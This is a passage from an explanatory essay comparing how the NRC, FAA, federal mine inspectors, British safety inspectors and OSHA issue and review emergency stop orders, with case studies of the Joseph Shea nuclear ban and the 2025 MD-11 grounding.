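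The staff have five days after receiving the motion to respond in writing. The board can call live witnesses if that would help it decide, but the rule allows no subpoenas or discovery for this purpose. This restriction hurts the recipient more, since the staff have often just completed their own investigation.

The order stays in force while the board considers the motion, and the board cannot suspend it. If the board finds adequate evidence, its ruling is the agency's final action on immediate effectiveness. If it finds the evidence inadequate, the order still binds the recipient until the commissioners who head the agency have reviewed the ruling. The rule sets no deadline for that review, so a recipient who wins before the board may wait longer for a final answer than one who loses.

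Recent rule changes have not altered this procedure. The eCFR, current to July 9, 2026, lists only one amendment to section 2.202 since the start of 2025, on March 30, 2026. The paragraph on orders that modify licences now refers to part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for reactors. The paragraphs on immediate effect do not mention part 53, and they keep the evidence test and the burdens of proof that the NRC confirmed in 2015.

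### Why the NRC added a quick challenge

Before the 1990s, the recipient of an immediately effective order had to obey it until the hearing ended, and the rules did not specifically require a prompt hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) proposed allowing recipients to challenge an order's immediate effectiveness by motion. The Commission put public safety ahead of private interests but accepted that fairness required it to accommodate recipients as far as it could without impeding its work. It expected boards to decide these motions within 15 days of receiving them. The final rule followed in May 1992.

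The test for adequate evidence is adapted from probable cause in criminal law. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Granting Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness)* (2020) quotes the Commission's 1992 definition. Adequate evidence exists when the staff know of facts, from reasonably trustworthy information, that are "sufficient to warrant a person of reasonable caution to believe" that the charges are true and that the order is necessary to protect public health, safety or interest. This standard requires much more than a hunch but less than a preponderance of the evidence.

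The 1990 proposal would have made the test fairly easy to pass. An affidavit from a knowledgeable NRC official could have been enough, even if the official had not witnessed the events. The board would have read the evidence in the light most favourable to the staff and drawn every inference in their favour, without weighing the staff's evidence against the recipient's.

A recipient could reasonably object that this leaves little room for a challenge. Suppose an inspector infers from a missing log entry that a technician skipped a safety check, and the technician swears that the entry is in another book. If the board must draw every inference against the technician, the sworn statement may help very little. The Commission answered that it might have to act on trustworthy information long before a full hearing could end, and that the test still protected people against insubstantial orders.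 In 1992 it conceded that someone could lose a job because of an order while the case went on, but it gave priority to health and safety.

The Commission also relied on court decisions that let agencies suspend companies, on adequate evidence, from bidding for government contracts. Courts had allowed this where the government's interest was significant and the risk of a mistake was slight. The Commission asserted that the same considerations supported its rule, but gave no figures on how often its orders had been wrong. The analogy is also imperfect, because a suspended bidder loses future contracts, whereas a plant that has to shut loses the business it already has.

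The NRC's materials also leave some doubt about whether a pause requires a violation. Section 2.202 lets the agency act on hazardous conditions alone, and in its 1990 proposal the NRC expected that immediate action would sometimes be necessary when nobody had broken a rule. Yet boards now apply a two-part test from a 2005 ruling about a company called Safety Light. The staff must have adequate evidence that the recipient violated a requirement, and that the violation was wilful or poses a risk that demands immediate action. Read literally, this test would prevent the NRC from defending an immediate order that addressed a new hazard when nobody had broken a rule. A board would probably avoid that result, since the regulation is broader than the test. The problem would be most serious in a field with few rules.

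### Who has to prove what

The 1992 rule left unclear who had to prove that the evidence was adequate. The question came up in the case of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In January 2006 the NRC barred him from the industry for five years, effective immediately, for allegedly helping to give the agency information he knew was incomplete or inaccurate. Although Geisen never challenged the order's immediate effect, one of the judges in his case worried that the rule seemed to require the target of an order to disprove it, including its merits, within 20 days.

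The Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled the matter in 2015 by defining two burdens. The recipient of an order has the burden of going forward, so it must start the challenge and produce evidence that the order lacks an adequate basis. A bare denial is not enough. The staff have the burden of persuasion, so they must convince the board that adequate evidence supports the order and that it needed to take effect immediately. The staff do not need a preponderance of the evidence, so they can win even if the two sides' evidence is equally convincing.

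The 2015 rule also confirmed that boards could hear live testimony. The Commission did not expect this to cause delay and added that any delay would not endanger the public, because the order would stay in force. That is true, but a delay would burden the recipient, who would have to obey the order in the meantime.

The same rulemaking nearly changed the law that would decide the NRC's next important case. The agency's rule against deliberate misconduct covers only people who actually know that they are causing a violation. The case involved Geisen, whom a federal jury had convicted of making false statements. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict if Geisen either knew the statements were false or deliberately avoided finding out. The jurors did not specify which they believed, so the NRC's board could not treat the conviction as proof of actual knowledge.

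In 2014 the Commission proposed to extend the rule to deliberate ignorance. One of the six commenters, James Lieberman, supported the change and thought the wording clearly excluded people who were merely reckless or careless. The other five opposed it, including the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group. They argued that staff would struggle to tell deliberate ignorance from negligence and might punish people for honest mistakes. They also thought a single case in almost 25 years was a poor reason to rewrite the rule. The Commission dropped the proposal. It agreed that the standard would be hard to apply, and it expected that evidence of deliberate ignorance would usually help prove actual knowledge anyway.

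### The order against Joseph Shea

On August 24, 2020, the NRC barred Joseph Shea, a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), from all NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. TVA is a federally owned power company with three nuclear plants. The NRC staff had concluded that Shea dismissed a manager, Beth Wetzel, partly because she had raised concerns about a "chilled work environment", where employees are afraid to report safety problems. The NRC forbids retaliation for raising such concerns.

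The dispute had begun in March 2018, when Wetzel's supervisor, Erin Henderson, complained to Shea that five employees, including Wetzel, were harassing her. In May, Wetzel sent Shea an email about her travel expenses in which she accused Henderson of using company procedures to punish people. Shea forwarded it to TVA's lawyers, who were already investigating. They concluded that Wetzel had made repeated unfounded accusations and recommended dismissing her. A board of TVA officials responsible for checking that personnel decisions were not retaliation agreed. TVA put Wetzel on paid leave in October and dismissed her in January 2019.

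The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Joseph Shea, Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (2020) contains a stronger circumstantial case than the order's eventual outcome might suggest. Shea had told the NRC that he dismissed Wetzel for being "disrespectful" to Henderson. The staff found that the lawyers' examples of disrespect were the concerns about the work environment that Wetzel had raised with them and the fears of reprisal that she had reported to Shea. Shea admitted that he had never counselled her about her behaviour.

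The staff later filed two affidavits and an investigation report that drew on sworn statements from more than twenty people. One participant in the review board had thought it unusual to dismiss Wetzel without first letting her respond. An internal TVA inquiry had found no evidence that employees in Henderson's group feared retaliation, but had concluded that Henderson's behaviour could lead to a chilled environment.

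The staff justified the ban by writing that the NRC lacked "reasonable assurance" that licensed work would be safe and lawful with Shea involved. The FDA can similarly stop an activity because assurance is missing, but section 2.202 also required the NRC staff to produce evidence for the charge behind the order.

On September 22, Shea moved to set aside the order's immediate effectiveness and requested a hearing on the order itself (Shea, 2020, *Joseph Shea's Motion to Set Aside the Immediate Effectiveness of an Order*). He argued mainly that the staff had no evidence that he knew the dismissal would break the rule. The board heard oral argument on October 16 (Nuclear Employer Alert, *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*) and ruled for him two to one on November 3.

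The majority, Judges Michael Gibson and Gary Arnold, based their decision on the word "knowingly". Shea knew that the NRC prohibited retaliation, but the majority held that he also had to know that his own actions violated that rule, and that carelessness on that point was not enough. Both the lawyers and the review board had told Shea that he could dismiss Wetzel. When Gibson asked whether the lawyers' investigation was mere "window dressing", the staff said that it was and that they would show this at the later hearing. The majority took this as an admission that the staff had not shown it yet. The judges wrote that the staff could add evidence after issuing an order but could not issue one in the hope of finding enough evidence later.

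Judge William Froehlich dissented. He thought it enough that Shea understood, or should have understood, his legal duties and had intentionally dismissed Wetzel in part for her complaints. The dismissal came soon after her complaints, and the NRC's investigators had found deliberate misconduct on a preponderance of the evidence. Froehlich also objected that the majority had weighed the two TVA reviews before anyone had cross-examined a witness. He worried that the ruling might make TVA employees hesitate to raise safety concerns while the case continued.

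His objection about weighing the evidence has some force. Under the 1990 proposal, the board would have drawn inferences in the staff's favour, and one possible inference was that Shea had used the reviews as cover. The majority said it was declining to weigh the evidence, but it took the reviews at face value, which helped Shea. The majority had the better argument on the meaning of "knowingly". The Commission had decided in 2015 to exclude even people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, so showing that Shea should have known could hardly be enough.

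The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with the majority on January 15, 2021. It described the staff's burden as "not heavy" and compared it to probable cause, but required adequate evidence of every element of the charge, including what Shea actually knew when he acted. A week later the staff rescinded the whole order without defending it at a hearing, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021).

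Shea's ban ended because the staff could not support one element of their charge at the time, and no judge ever decided whether he had retaliated against Wetzel. The NRC had also imposed a $606,942 penalty on TVA. In November 2021 a different panel dismissed most of that case but left for a hearing whether TVA had fired Wetzel for raising concerns, because the facts were still in dispute. Five days later the staff withdrew the remaining charge and the penalty, as the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) records.

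### A quick challenge that took four months

| Step | What the NRC's rules provide | Shea's case |
|---|---|---|
| Order takes effect | On issue | August 24, 2020 |
| Recipient files a motion | Within 20 days, unless the order sets another period | September 22; the order allowed 30 days |
| Staff respond | Within 5 days of receipt | September 28; the fifth day was a Sunday |
| Board decides | "Expeditiously"; the 1990 proposal expected 15 days | November 3 |
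| Commissioners review a ruling for the recipient | No deadline | January 15, 2021 |

Shea used 29 of the 30 days the order gave him, so the first month was partly his own choice. Even so, the commissioners ruled 115 days after he filed his motion. That is longer than the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen* for a full hearing and decision, and Shea had only a preliminary ruling by then. The board rejected his due process claim, partly because he could contest the ban through the motion. The ban also harmed him less than it might have, since TVA had moved him to a job that didn't involve licensed nuclear work.

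Delay of this kind weakens the argument for a low standard of evidence, as it did at the chlorine plant, where leaving a bad valve in use carried an expected cost of $10 million. If a board corrects a mistaken closure there after 15 days, the mistake costs $3 million, and closing first is the better bet when the probability that the valve is bad exceeds

3 / (10 + 3) ≈ 23%

Probable cause would probably satisfy that. If the owner has to wait 115 days, the mistake costs $23 million and the threshold becomes

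23 / (10 + 23) ≈ 70%

On those figures, evidence that only just made the danger more likely than not would be too weak to justify closing first.

The staff also took seven months to issue the ban after finishing their investigation of Shea in January 2020. In the meantime he had a chance to give his side at an enforcement conference, which was a useful safeguard. But it is hard to see why the staff, having waited seven months, could not wait a little longer for a hearing.

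### Stopping a person and stopping a reactor

The order against Shea concerned his conduct, and the challenge to it succeeded because the charge depended on what he knew. A pause on a physical activity can raise much simpler questions. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. A sleeping operator may miss an alarm, so the danger was clear whatever the operators believed about the regulations.

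The NRC issued that order before it created its quick challenge procedure. Under the current rule, the staff could probably defend a similar order with an inspector's affidavit and statements from people who worked those shifts. They would still need to show that the danger required an immediate stop, but most of the evidence would concern things people had seen.

The test would be harder to meet for a hazard nobody had observed in the activity itself, like the one behind the FDA's January 2026 hold on RGX-121. The staff might persuade a board by analogy if the two products were similar enough and the possible harm was grave. They would probably lose if they could show only that important safety data were missing.

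## Emergency orders in aviation, mines and British workplaces

The NRC took seven months to prepare its order against Joseph Shea, but a mine inspector who finds a cracked roof above a working crew may have only minutes to act. Aviation, mining and British workplace law all let an order take effect before any hearing, and often let a single official issue it. They differ most in what reviewers consider when the recipient objects. Some ask whether the official acted reasonably at the time, and others ask whether the danger was real.

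### The FAA's emergency powers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gets its broadest emergency power from section 46105(c) of title 49 of the U.S. Code. If the agency's head "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" that affects air safety and needs immediate action, the FAA can issue orders or regulations at once, with or without notice. It must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. The FAA relied on this section when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

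An official's opinion is enough to trigger the order, and that opinion does not correspond to a fixed standard of proof. The statutory section also provides no fast review. Challengers ordinarily petition a federal court of appeals, and the U.S. Code gives them 60 days to file.

Section 44709 covers certificates, which pilots, airlines, repair stations and aircraft designs all need. The FAA may suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides, after an inspection or other investigation, that air safety and the public interest require it. Under the U.S. Code, the agency must normally let the holder answer the charges first. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and the appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can act without hearing the holder first, and the order stays in force during the appeal.

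The head of the FAA can leave this decision to other officials. According to the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, the agency's chief counsel, deputy chief counsels and assistant chief counsel for enforcement can all issue certificate orders. As lawyers, they presumably rely on inspectors for the technical facts.

Since 2000 the NTSB has also reviewed whether an emergency exists. Congress added this step after the FAA's long dispute with Bob Hoover, a famous airshow pilot. The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to file a petition, which can be a simple letter with the order attached. The FAA may reply within two days. An administrative law judge rules within five days of the filing, without a hearing, but may ask both sides for more information.

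If the judge finds no emergency, the order is suspended until the appeal ends, and the FAA cannot take that ruling to the full board. Shea, by contrast, stayed barred for ten weeks after his NRC board ruled in his favor. The FAA's rules exclude some cases from the judge's review, including revocations for certain drug crimes and for fraud involving counterfeit aircraft parts.

### Taking the FAA's word for the facts

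The judge must still assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. Under the rule in the eCFR, the judge decides whether, on those facts, suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise aviation safety. Since 2012 the judge has also considered evidence, where appropriate, on whether the emergency finding was proper.

Suppose the FAA revokes a charter pilot's certificate for flying three times with a known fuel leak. If the pilot swears that someone else was at the controls, the judge must ignore that for now. The judge could probably consider an affidavit that the pilot has an injured leg and cannot fly for three months, because it bears on whether anyone is in danger in the meantime. A mechanic's statement that the leak was tiny is harder to classify, because it concerns both what happened and how urgent the danger was.

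Under the NTSB's interim rules of 2000, judges asked only whether the FAA had abused its discretion. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reported that none of the first 24 applicants won a suspension. The NTSB dropped that test in a 2003 rule (Federal Register, 2003) because it thought its own expertise in aviation safety entitled it to disagree with the FAA about urgency. Several commenters wanted the NTSB to make the FAA prove the emergency by a preponderance of the evidence. The NTSB refused because it considered an emergency finding "essentially a judgment call" and because a full hearing on the facts would follow soon. It gave neither side a burden of proof in the usual sense.

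The NTSB also said that deliberate misconduct often justifies an immediate order, because a pilot who defies the rules may be more dangerous than one who breaks them by accident, since other people cannot predict what the defiant pilot will do next. This is a better defence of the wilfulness trigger than the NRC's general appeal to integrity, because it concerns what the person might do before the hearing.

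Petitioners often argued that the FAA would have acted sooner in a real emergency. The NTSB accepted that delay might occasionally be relevant, but held that a slow investigation does not invalidate an otherwise proper emergency finding. That seems right where investigators needed the time to discover the danger, but less so where they had known the main facts for months.

The emergency review is fast, but it cannot correct a mistake about the facts. If the FAA has accused the wrong pilot, the pilot must wait for the full hearing, which must start within 30 days after the NTSB receives the appeal. The FAA must then prove its charges by a preponderance of the evidence, and the NTSB need not accept the FAA's findings of fact. The judge announces a decision at the end of the hearing, and the NTSB must finish any further appeal within 60 days of the original appeal.

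That is faster than the timetable in *Mallen* or the one in Shea's case, but 60 days is still long enough to affect how much evidence the FAA should have before it acts. At the chlorine plant, a mistaken closure of that length would cost $12 million, against the $10 million expected cost of leaving a bad valve in use. Closing first is then the better bet when the probability that the valve is bad exceeds

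12 / (10 + 12) ≈ 55%

If someone could correct the mistake after five days, the threshold would fall to about 9%. The five-day review does not lower it that far because the judge accepts the detector reading without checking it.

A certificate holder who loses at the NTSB can appeal to a federal district court. Under the Pilot's Bill of Rights, a 2012 law, the court can give the FAA's decision "full independent review", but an emergency order stays in force until that appeal ends, according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

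### Grounding the MD-11

On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo plane, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The plane crashed within seconds, killing its three pilots and at least 12 people on the ground. UPS grounded its other MD-11s on November 7, the aviation journalist Meg Godlewski reported. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, recommended grounding all MD-11s, and the FAA ordered it on November 8 (Broderick, 2025, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*).

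The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding safety rule for a type of aircraft, under its general authority to make rules, which is separate from the two powers described above. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) gives the trigger as an unsafe condition "likely to exist or develop" in other aircraft of the same design. The agency skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger and invited comments afterwards. The NTSB's five-day review did not apply because it covers only orders against certificates. An airline that objected would probably have had to go to a court of appeals.

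On November 8, as the FAA acknowledged, the reason the engine had come off was still under investigation. A maintenance mistake on that one aircraft could have explained it. The agency had strong evidence of a serious failure on one plane and could reasonably infer that the same thing could happen on others. It is doubtful that this amounted to probable cause about any other particular plane, but it was a sensible basis for a stop, given the harm a second crash could do.

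Six days later the FAA extended the grounding to the older DC-10 and MD-10, because their engine mounts were similar in design. Together, the two directives covered 167 US-registered aircraft. Like the FDA's hold on RGX-121, the extension rested on an analogy between products, but inspectors could check this analogy by looking at the aircraft.

Inspections showed that the fault extended beyond the aircraft that crashed. Investigators traced the crash to fatigue cracks that began in a race, the steel ring around a bearing in the engine mount. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found fractured races on three. AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports* adds that inspectors found a race that had slipped out of position on one DC-10. These findings don't show that the four planes were about to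 lose an engine. Investigators counted ten earlier bearing failures on MD-11s, none of which had caused a crash.

Once the grounding was in force, no plane could fly until its operator had inspected and repaired it using a method that the manager of the FAA's Continued Operational Safety Branch had approved. So the FAA acted first on evidence of danger, then put the burden on operators to show that each plane was safe, much as the FDA does with a drug trial.

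On April 24, 2026, McGarvey (2026), a member of Congress from Kentucky, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently, citing at least ten earlier accidents that had each destroyed an MD-11. The FAA instead approved Boeing's procedure for returning the plane to service, and FedEx resumed flights in early May, as Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported. Each plane needed new bearings and more frequent inspections.

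The grounding had lasted about six months. At a hearing later in May, the chair of the NTSB (2026) said the agency hoped to finish its report on the crash by May 2027. Requiring the fleet to stay grounded until investigators had formally established the cause could have doubled or tripled the length of the pause. To end the grounding, the FAA needed to know only enough to find and fix the dangerous part.

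It is harder to explain why the FAA did not act sooner. In September 2007 a repair company had found a broken bearing race and a crack in one of the lugs, the metal loops that hold the engine mount to the wing. Boeing told the FAA this was not a safety issue because a second lug would hold if the first failed. An FAA adviser testified in 2026 that the safety review Boeing had agreed with the agency did not include the crack itself, and that the conclusion might well have been different if it had.

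Later reports were just as scattered. Of the ten earlier failures, operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. In 2014 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to postpone the first detailed inspection of parts including the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The cracked lug in 2007 had come from a plane with 6,058 flights. At the hearings, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026).

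The FAA could stop the whole fleet within four days of a crash, but it had no reason to use that power while it believed the bearing was harmless. A lower standard of evidence would not have helped much, because the agency knew about some of the warning signs and thought they had an innocent explanation.

### The mine inspector's order

Under section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, or Mine Act, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger at a mine must order people out of the affected area, with exceptions such as those needed to fix the problem. The act defines imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before it can be abated. The inspector must issue the order even if the operator has broken no rule. The Mine Act protects miners and is separate from the surface-mining law that the Supreme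 Court upheld in *Hodel*.

The inspector must issue the order, whereas the FAA may choose whether to use its emergency powers. This duty makes it somewhat easier for an inspector to resist a manager who complains about lost production. The act also requires the operator to pay miners for the rest of the interrupted shift, even if a reviewer later overturns the order, so they lose less pay by leaving.

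The operator has 30 days to challenge the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency that works much like a court. The commission must promptly offer a hearing, but the act sets no fixed deadline for a decision. The act also bars the commission and the courts from granting temporary relief from the order.

This rule is stricter than the FAA's, but it often costs the operator less because the order covers only the area in danger and ends as soon as an inspector finds the danger has gone. A crew that bolts up a loose section of roof may be back at work the same day. The order costs the operator much more when the operator thinks there was no danger in the first place.

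The commission gives inspectors considerable discretion. In *Rochester & Pittsburgh Coal* (1989) it followed *Old Ben Coal* (1975), in which a court told reviewers to support an inspector's decision unless the inspector had abused his discretion or authority. The court reasoned that inspectors are responsible for miners' lives and have to decide quickly.

Later rulings limited this deference. In *Utah Power & Light* (1991), the commission required a reasonable potential for death or serious injury within a short time. Inspectors who act in good faith can therefore still abuse their discretion, for example by using section 107(a) against a hazard that might hurt someone months later. But they do not have to calculate the odds of an accident.

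In *Island Creek Coal* (1993) the commission added that an inspector must make a reasonable investigation, as far as the circumstances allow, and decide on the facts known or reasonably available. The judge need not accept the inspector's perception of danger. The government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the inspector's conclusion was reasonable, but it does not have to show that the roof would probably have fallen.

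Suppose an inspector sees fresh cracks in a mine roof, hears the rock shifting and orders everyone out of the section. Engineers drill into the roof the next week and find that it was sound. The order would probably survive a challenge, because the cracks and the noise were good reasons to act. It would be less likely to survive if a gauge beside the inspector had shown that the roof was not moving and the inspector had never looked at it.

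### Prohibition notices and the Chevron case

British inspectors have a similar power, with a different kind of review. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector may serve a prohibition notice ordering an activity to stop if the inspector believes it involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. The notice must identify what creates the risk. It can take effect immediately, and the activity may not resume until someone has put those matters right. As in the Mine Act, no breach of the law is necessary. The injury also need not be imminent, so an inspector can serve a notice before a dangerous job has begun.

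The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel the notice, affirm it or change its terms. Under section 24, an appeal does not suspend a prohibition notice unless the tribunal, on request, orders a suspension. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, which is a milder order to correct a breach by a set date. Parliament evidently thought that the risk of serious injury justified reversing the usual rule, but it let the tribunal make exceptions, which the US commission cannot do for a mine. The act sets no deadline for the tribunal's decision.

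In *Railtrack v Smallwood* (2001), a case about a railway signal involved in the Ladbroke Grove train crash, the High Court held that the tribunal must form its own view of the risk while giving due weight to the inspector's expertise. Although section 22 uses the word "opinion", the tribunal cannot ask only whether the inspector held one honestly and reasonably. The decision left open whether the tribunal could use evidence that the inspector never had.

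The UK Supreme Court answered this question in 2018, in a case about corroded metal on a North Sea offshore installation. Inspectors visiting Chevron's Captain installation in April 2013 thought that corrosion had weakened the stairways and platforms leading to the helicopter deck. They feared that someone could fall through, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed and later had the metalwork tested onshore. The tests indicated that it had been strong enough and that nobody had been at risk of falling through.

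The employment tribunal took the test results into account and cancelled the notice. Scotland's highest civil court agreed. But in *Hague v Rotary Yorkshire* (2015), the English Court of Appeal had limited the tribunal to considering what the inspector knew or ought to have known when serving the notice.

The argument for the English approach was that inspectors have to act on what they can see. If a tribunal can later cancel a sound decision because of a laboratory test that nobody could have run on the day, inspectors might wait for certainty, and a worker could die in the meantime. This is a serious concern, and much the same one led the American court to defer to mine inspectors.

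The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Chevron. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The tribunal therefore has to decide whether the risk existed when the inspector served the notice, and it may use later evidence that helps answer that question. Cancelling the notice need not imply criticism of the inspector. The court did not think that a fuller review would make the notice less effective, since it can take effect at once and normally stays in force during the appeal.

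The court's answer seems logically persuasive, but it does not show how inspectors behave. An inspector whose notices tribunals keep cancelling may become more cautious about issuing them, even if no judgment criticises the inspector. However, a notice can damage a company's reputation long after work has resumed, and it is hard to justify leaving it in place once everyone knows the metal was sound.

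The tribunal still assesses the risk as it was on the day of the notice, so an employer cannot win by repairing the stairs afterwards and presenting a test of the new ones. If later tests show that the original metal was weaker than it looked, the tribunal can also use them to uphold a notice based on little more than visible rust.

### Reasonable at the time, or right about the danger

The three regimes have fairly similar rules on who decides and whether the order stays in force, but they differ much more in the questions reviewers ask.

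| | FAA emergency order against a certificate | Mine Act withdrawal order | British prohibition notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Air safety requires action, and an emergency exists | Imminent danger | Inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious personal injury |
| Who decides | Head of the FAA or its senior lawyers | Inspector | Inspector |
| Speed of review | 5 days on the emergency, 60 days on the whole case | Prompt hearing, no fixed deadline for a decision | No fixed deadline |
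| What the reviewer considers | First the FAA's alleged facts, assumed true, and evidence on urgency; later all the evidence | Whether the inspector's conclusion was reasonable on the facts known or available | All evidence of the risk when the inspector served the notice |
| In force meanwhile? | Yes, unless the judge finds no emergency | Yes, with no temporary relief | Yes, unless the tribunal suspends it |

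Suppose the detector correctly registered chlorine, but the gas came from a cleaning tank, and the owner can prove this two weeks after the closure. Under the FAA's procedure, an agency that had alleged a leaking valve would win the five-day review, because the judge would assume the valve was leaking, but the owner would have a good chance at the full hearing. Under the Mine Act approach, the order would probably stand unless the inspector could easily have checked the tank. A British tribunal would probably cancel the notice if the tank posed no serious risk of its own, without having to find the inspector at fault.

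Asking whether the official acted reasonably makes most sense when the official faces the consequences, as in a disciplinary case or a lawsuit for damages. It is a poor test of whether a pause should continue, because it leaves out evidence found since the pause began. The Mine Act partly avoids this problem by requiring an inspector to end the order once the danger has gone, but the operator then depends on an inspector to accept the new evidence.

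The British test, which asks whether the danger was real, is harder to apply when the danger is a matter of chance. A laboratory can show that a metal stair would have held a person's weight. But if a valve with a 5% chance of bursting within ten days does not burst, that hardly shows there was no risk, because such a valve would survive 19 times out of 20. A tribunal would need evidence about the valve itself, such as the size of a crack in it. When nobody can examine the source of a hazard closely enough to settle the question, a reviewer may have to rely on much the same uncertain evidence as the official who ordered the pause.

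## Requiring a judge's order first

Every regime described so far lets officials stop an activity before anyone outside their agency has examined the evidence. Some American safety laws instead require the agency to persuade a judge first, and the activity can continue until the judge orders it to stop.

The case for requiring a judge's order first begins with Justice Jackson's worry in *Ewing* that an agency can ruin a business before any hearing. A small manufacturer that has to close for three months may lose its customers and its bank loan for good. Agencies also get orders wrong. Joseph Shea stayed barred from licensed nuclear work for almost five months on a charge that the NRC's staff could not support. The officials who order a pause have often investigated the case themselves, which makes its weak points harder for them to see. They also answer to superiors who may want a pause for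 reasons that have little to do with safety.

A federal judge has life tenure and is harder to pressure. Going to court also forces the agency to produce its evidence before anyone loses anything. Perez describes a June 2026 directive in which the US government, without disclosing a specific national-security finding, made the AI company Anthropic cut off foreign users from two of its models. A judge might well have asked for such a finding, although courts often defer to the government on national security. The delay can be short, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day the agency asks for one, if necessary without hearing the other side.

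### The inspector who can only warn

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects most American workplaces. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (29 U.S.C. 662) gives it emergency power over imminent dangers, defined much as in the Mine Act. But an inspector who finds such a danger cannot order anyone out. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* requires the inspector to warn the workers and the employer of the danger and tell them that he is recommending that the Secretary of Labor go to court.

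If the Secretary agrees, a federal district court can order the employer to remove the danger and keep everyone away from it except those needed to fix it or shut the process down safely. A restraining order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

Suppose an inspector finds two men working in a deep trench with unsupported sides. She can warn them that it may collapse and urge their employer to get them out. If the employer refuses, she has to call her office while the men decide for themselves whether to stay. Most employers would presumably give in, since ignoring the warning would look terrible if the trench collapsed. Others settle once the government sues. In *Department of Labor v. Nu-Way Products Company Inc* (E.D. Ark. 2019), a pool and spa company agreed to an injunction after the Secretary of Labor petitioned under section 13.

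Congress considered giving the department more power than this. MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes a three-year fight over the act. Industry, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, campaigned against the broad powers that President Lyndon Johnson's 1968 bill would have given the Secretary, and the bill never came to a vote. President Richard Nixon then proposed giving most of those powers to a five-person board, a plan that business supported and unions opposed. In late 1970 the Senate passed a compromise that would have let the Secretary close a plant in cases of imminent danger, while the House passed a version closer to Nixon's.

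The committee that reconciled the two bills leaned towards labour and adopted the Senate bill almost unchanged. Its only significant concession was to delete the closure power. Nixon accepted the result, and the House Republicans who had opposed the bill gave up. The deletion looks more like a compromise to secure a deal than a considered judgment that courts are better at assessing whether a trench is dangerous. Only a year earlier, Congress had let federal inspectors order miners out of coal mines on their own authority.

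The Supreme Court discussed this history in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) and noted that Congress had also rejected a "strike with pay" clause, which would have made employers pay workers who stayed away for safety reasons. The Court still upheld a Labor Department rule that protects workers from reprisals if they refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get the danger fixed another way. The men in the trench can therefore climb out, but unlike miners whom an inspector orders out, they may lose the day's wages.

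Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, codified as *Imminent hazards* in the U.S. Code, also lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission go to court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk" of death, serious illness or severe injury. The commission can sue to seize the product, or sue its manufacturer, distributor or retailer, even if the product is already subject to a safety rule. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §2061*, the court can order public warnings, recalls, repairs and refunds. Congress made filing easier by not requiring the commission to compare an order's costs with its benefits first, but the commission still needs a court to issue the order.

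### What the agency has to prove

The Supreme Court set out the usual test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided, in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The case was about Navy sonar training off southern California and the harm it might do to whales. The party asking for the injunction must show that:

1. it is likely to succeed on the merits of its case;
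2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of equities, roughly the hardship to each side, tips in its favour;
4. the injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court said the lower courts had been too lenient in accepting a mere possibility of irreparable harm. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), it applied the same test to a federal labour agency seeking an injunction, and said courts should use that test unless Congress has clearly told them otherwise.

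An agency that can issue its own orders avoids most of this. The FDA can hold a trial because a study is missing, without predicting that anyone will be hurt. The NRC's staff need adequate evidence, but they don't have to show that they will probably win the full hearing. Neither agency has to prove that the danger outweighs the operator's losses. In court, an agency has to address all of these points and persuade a judge outside the agency.

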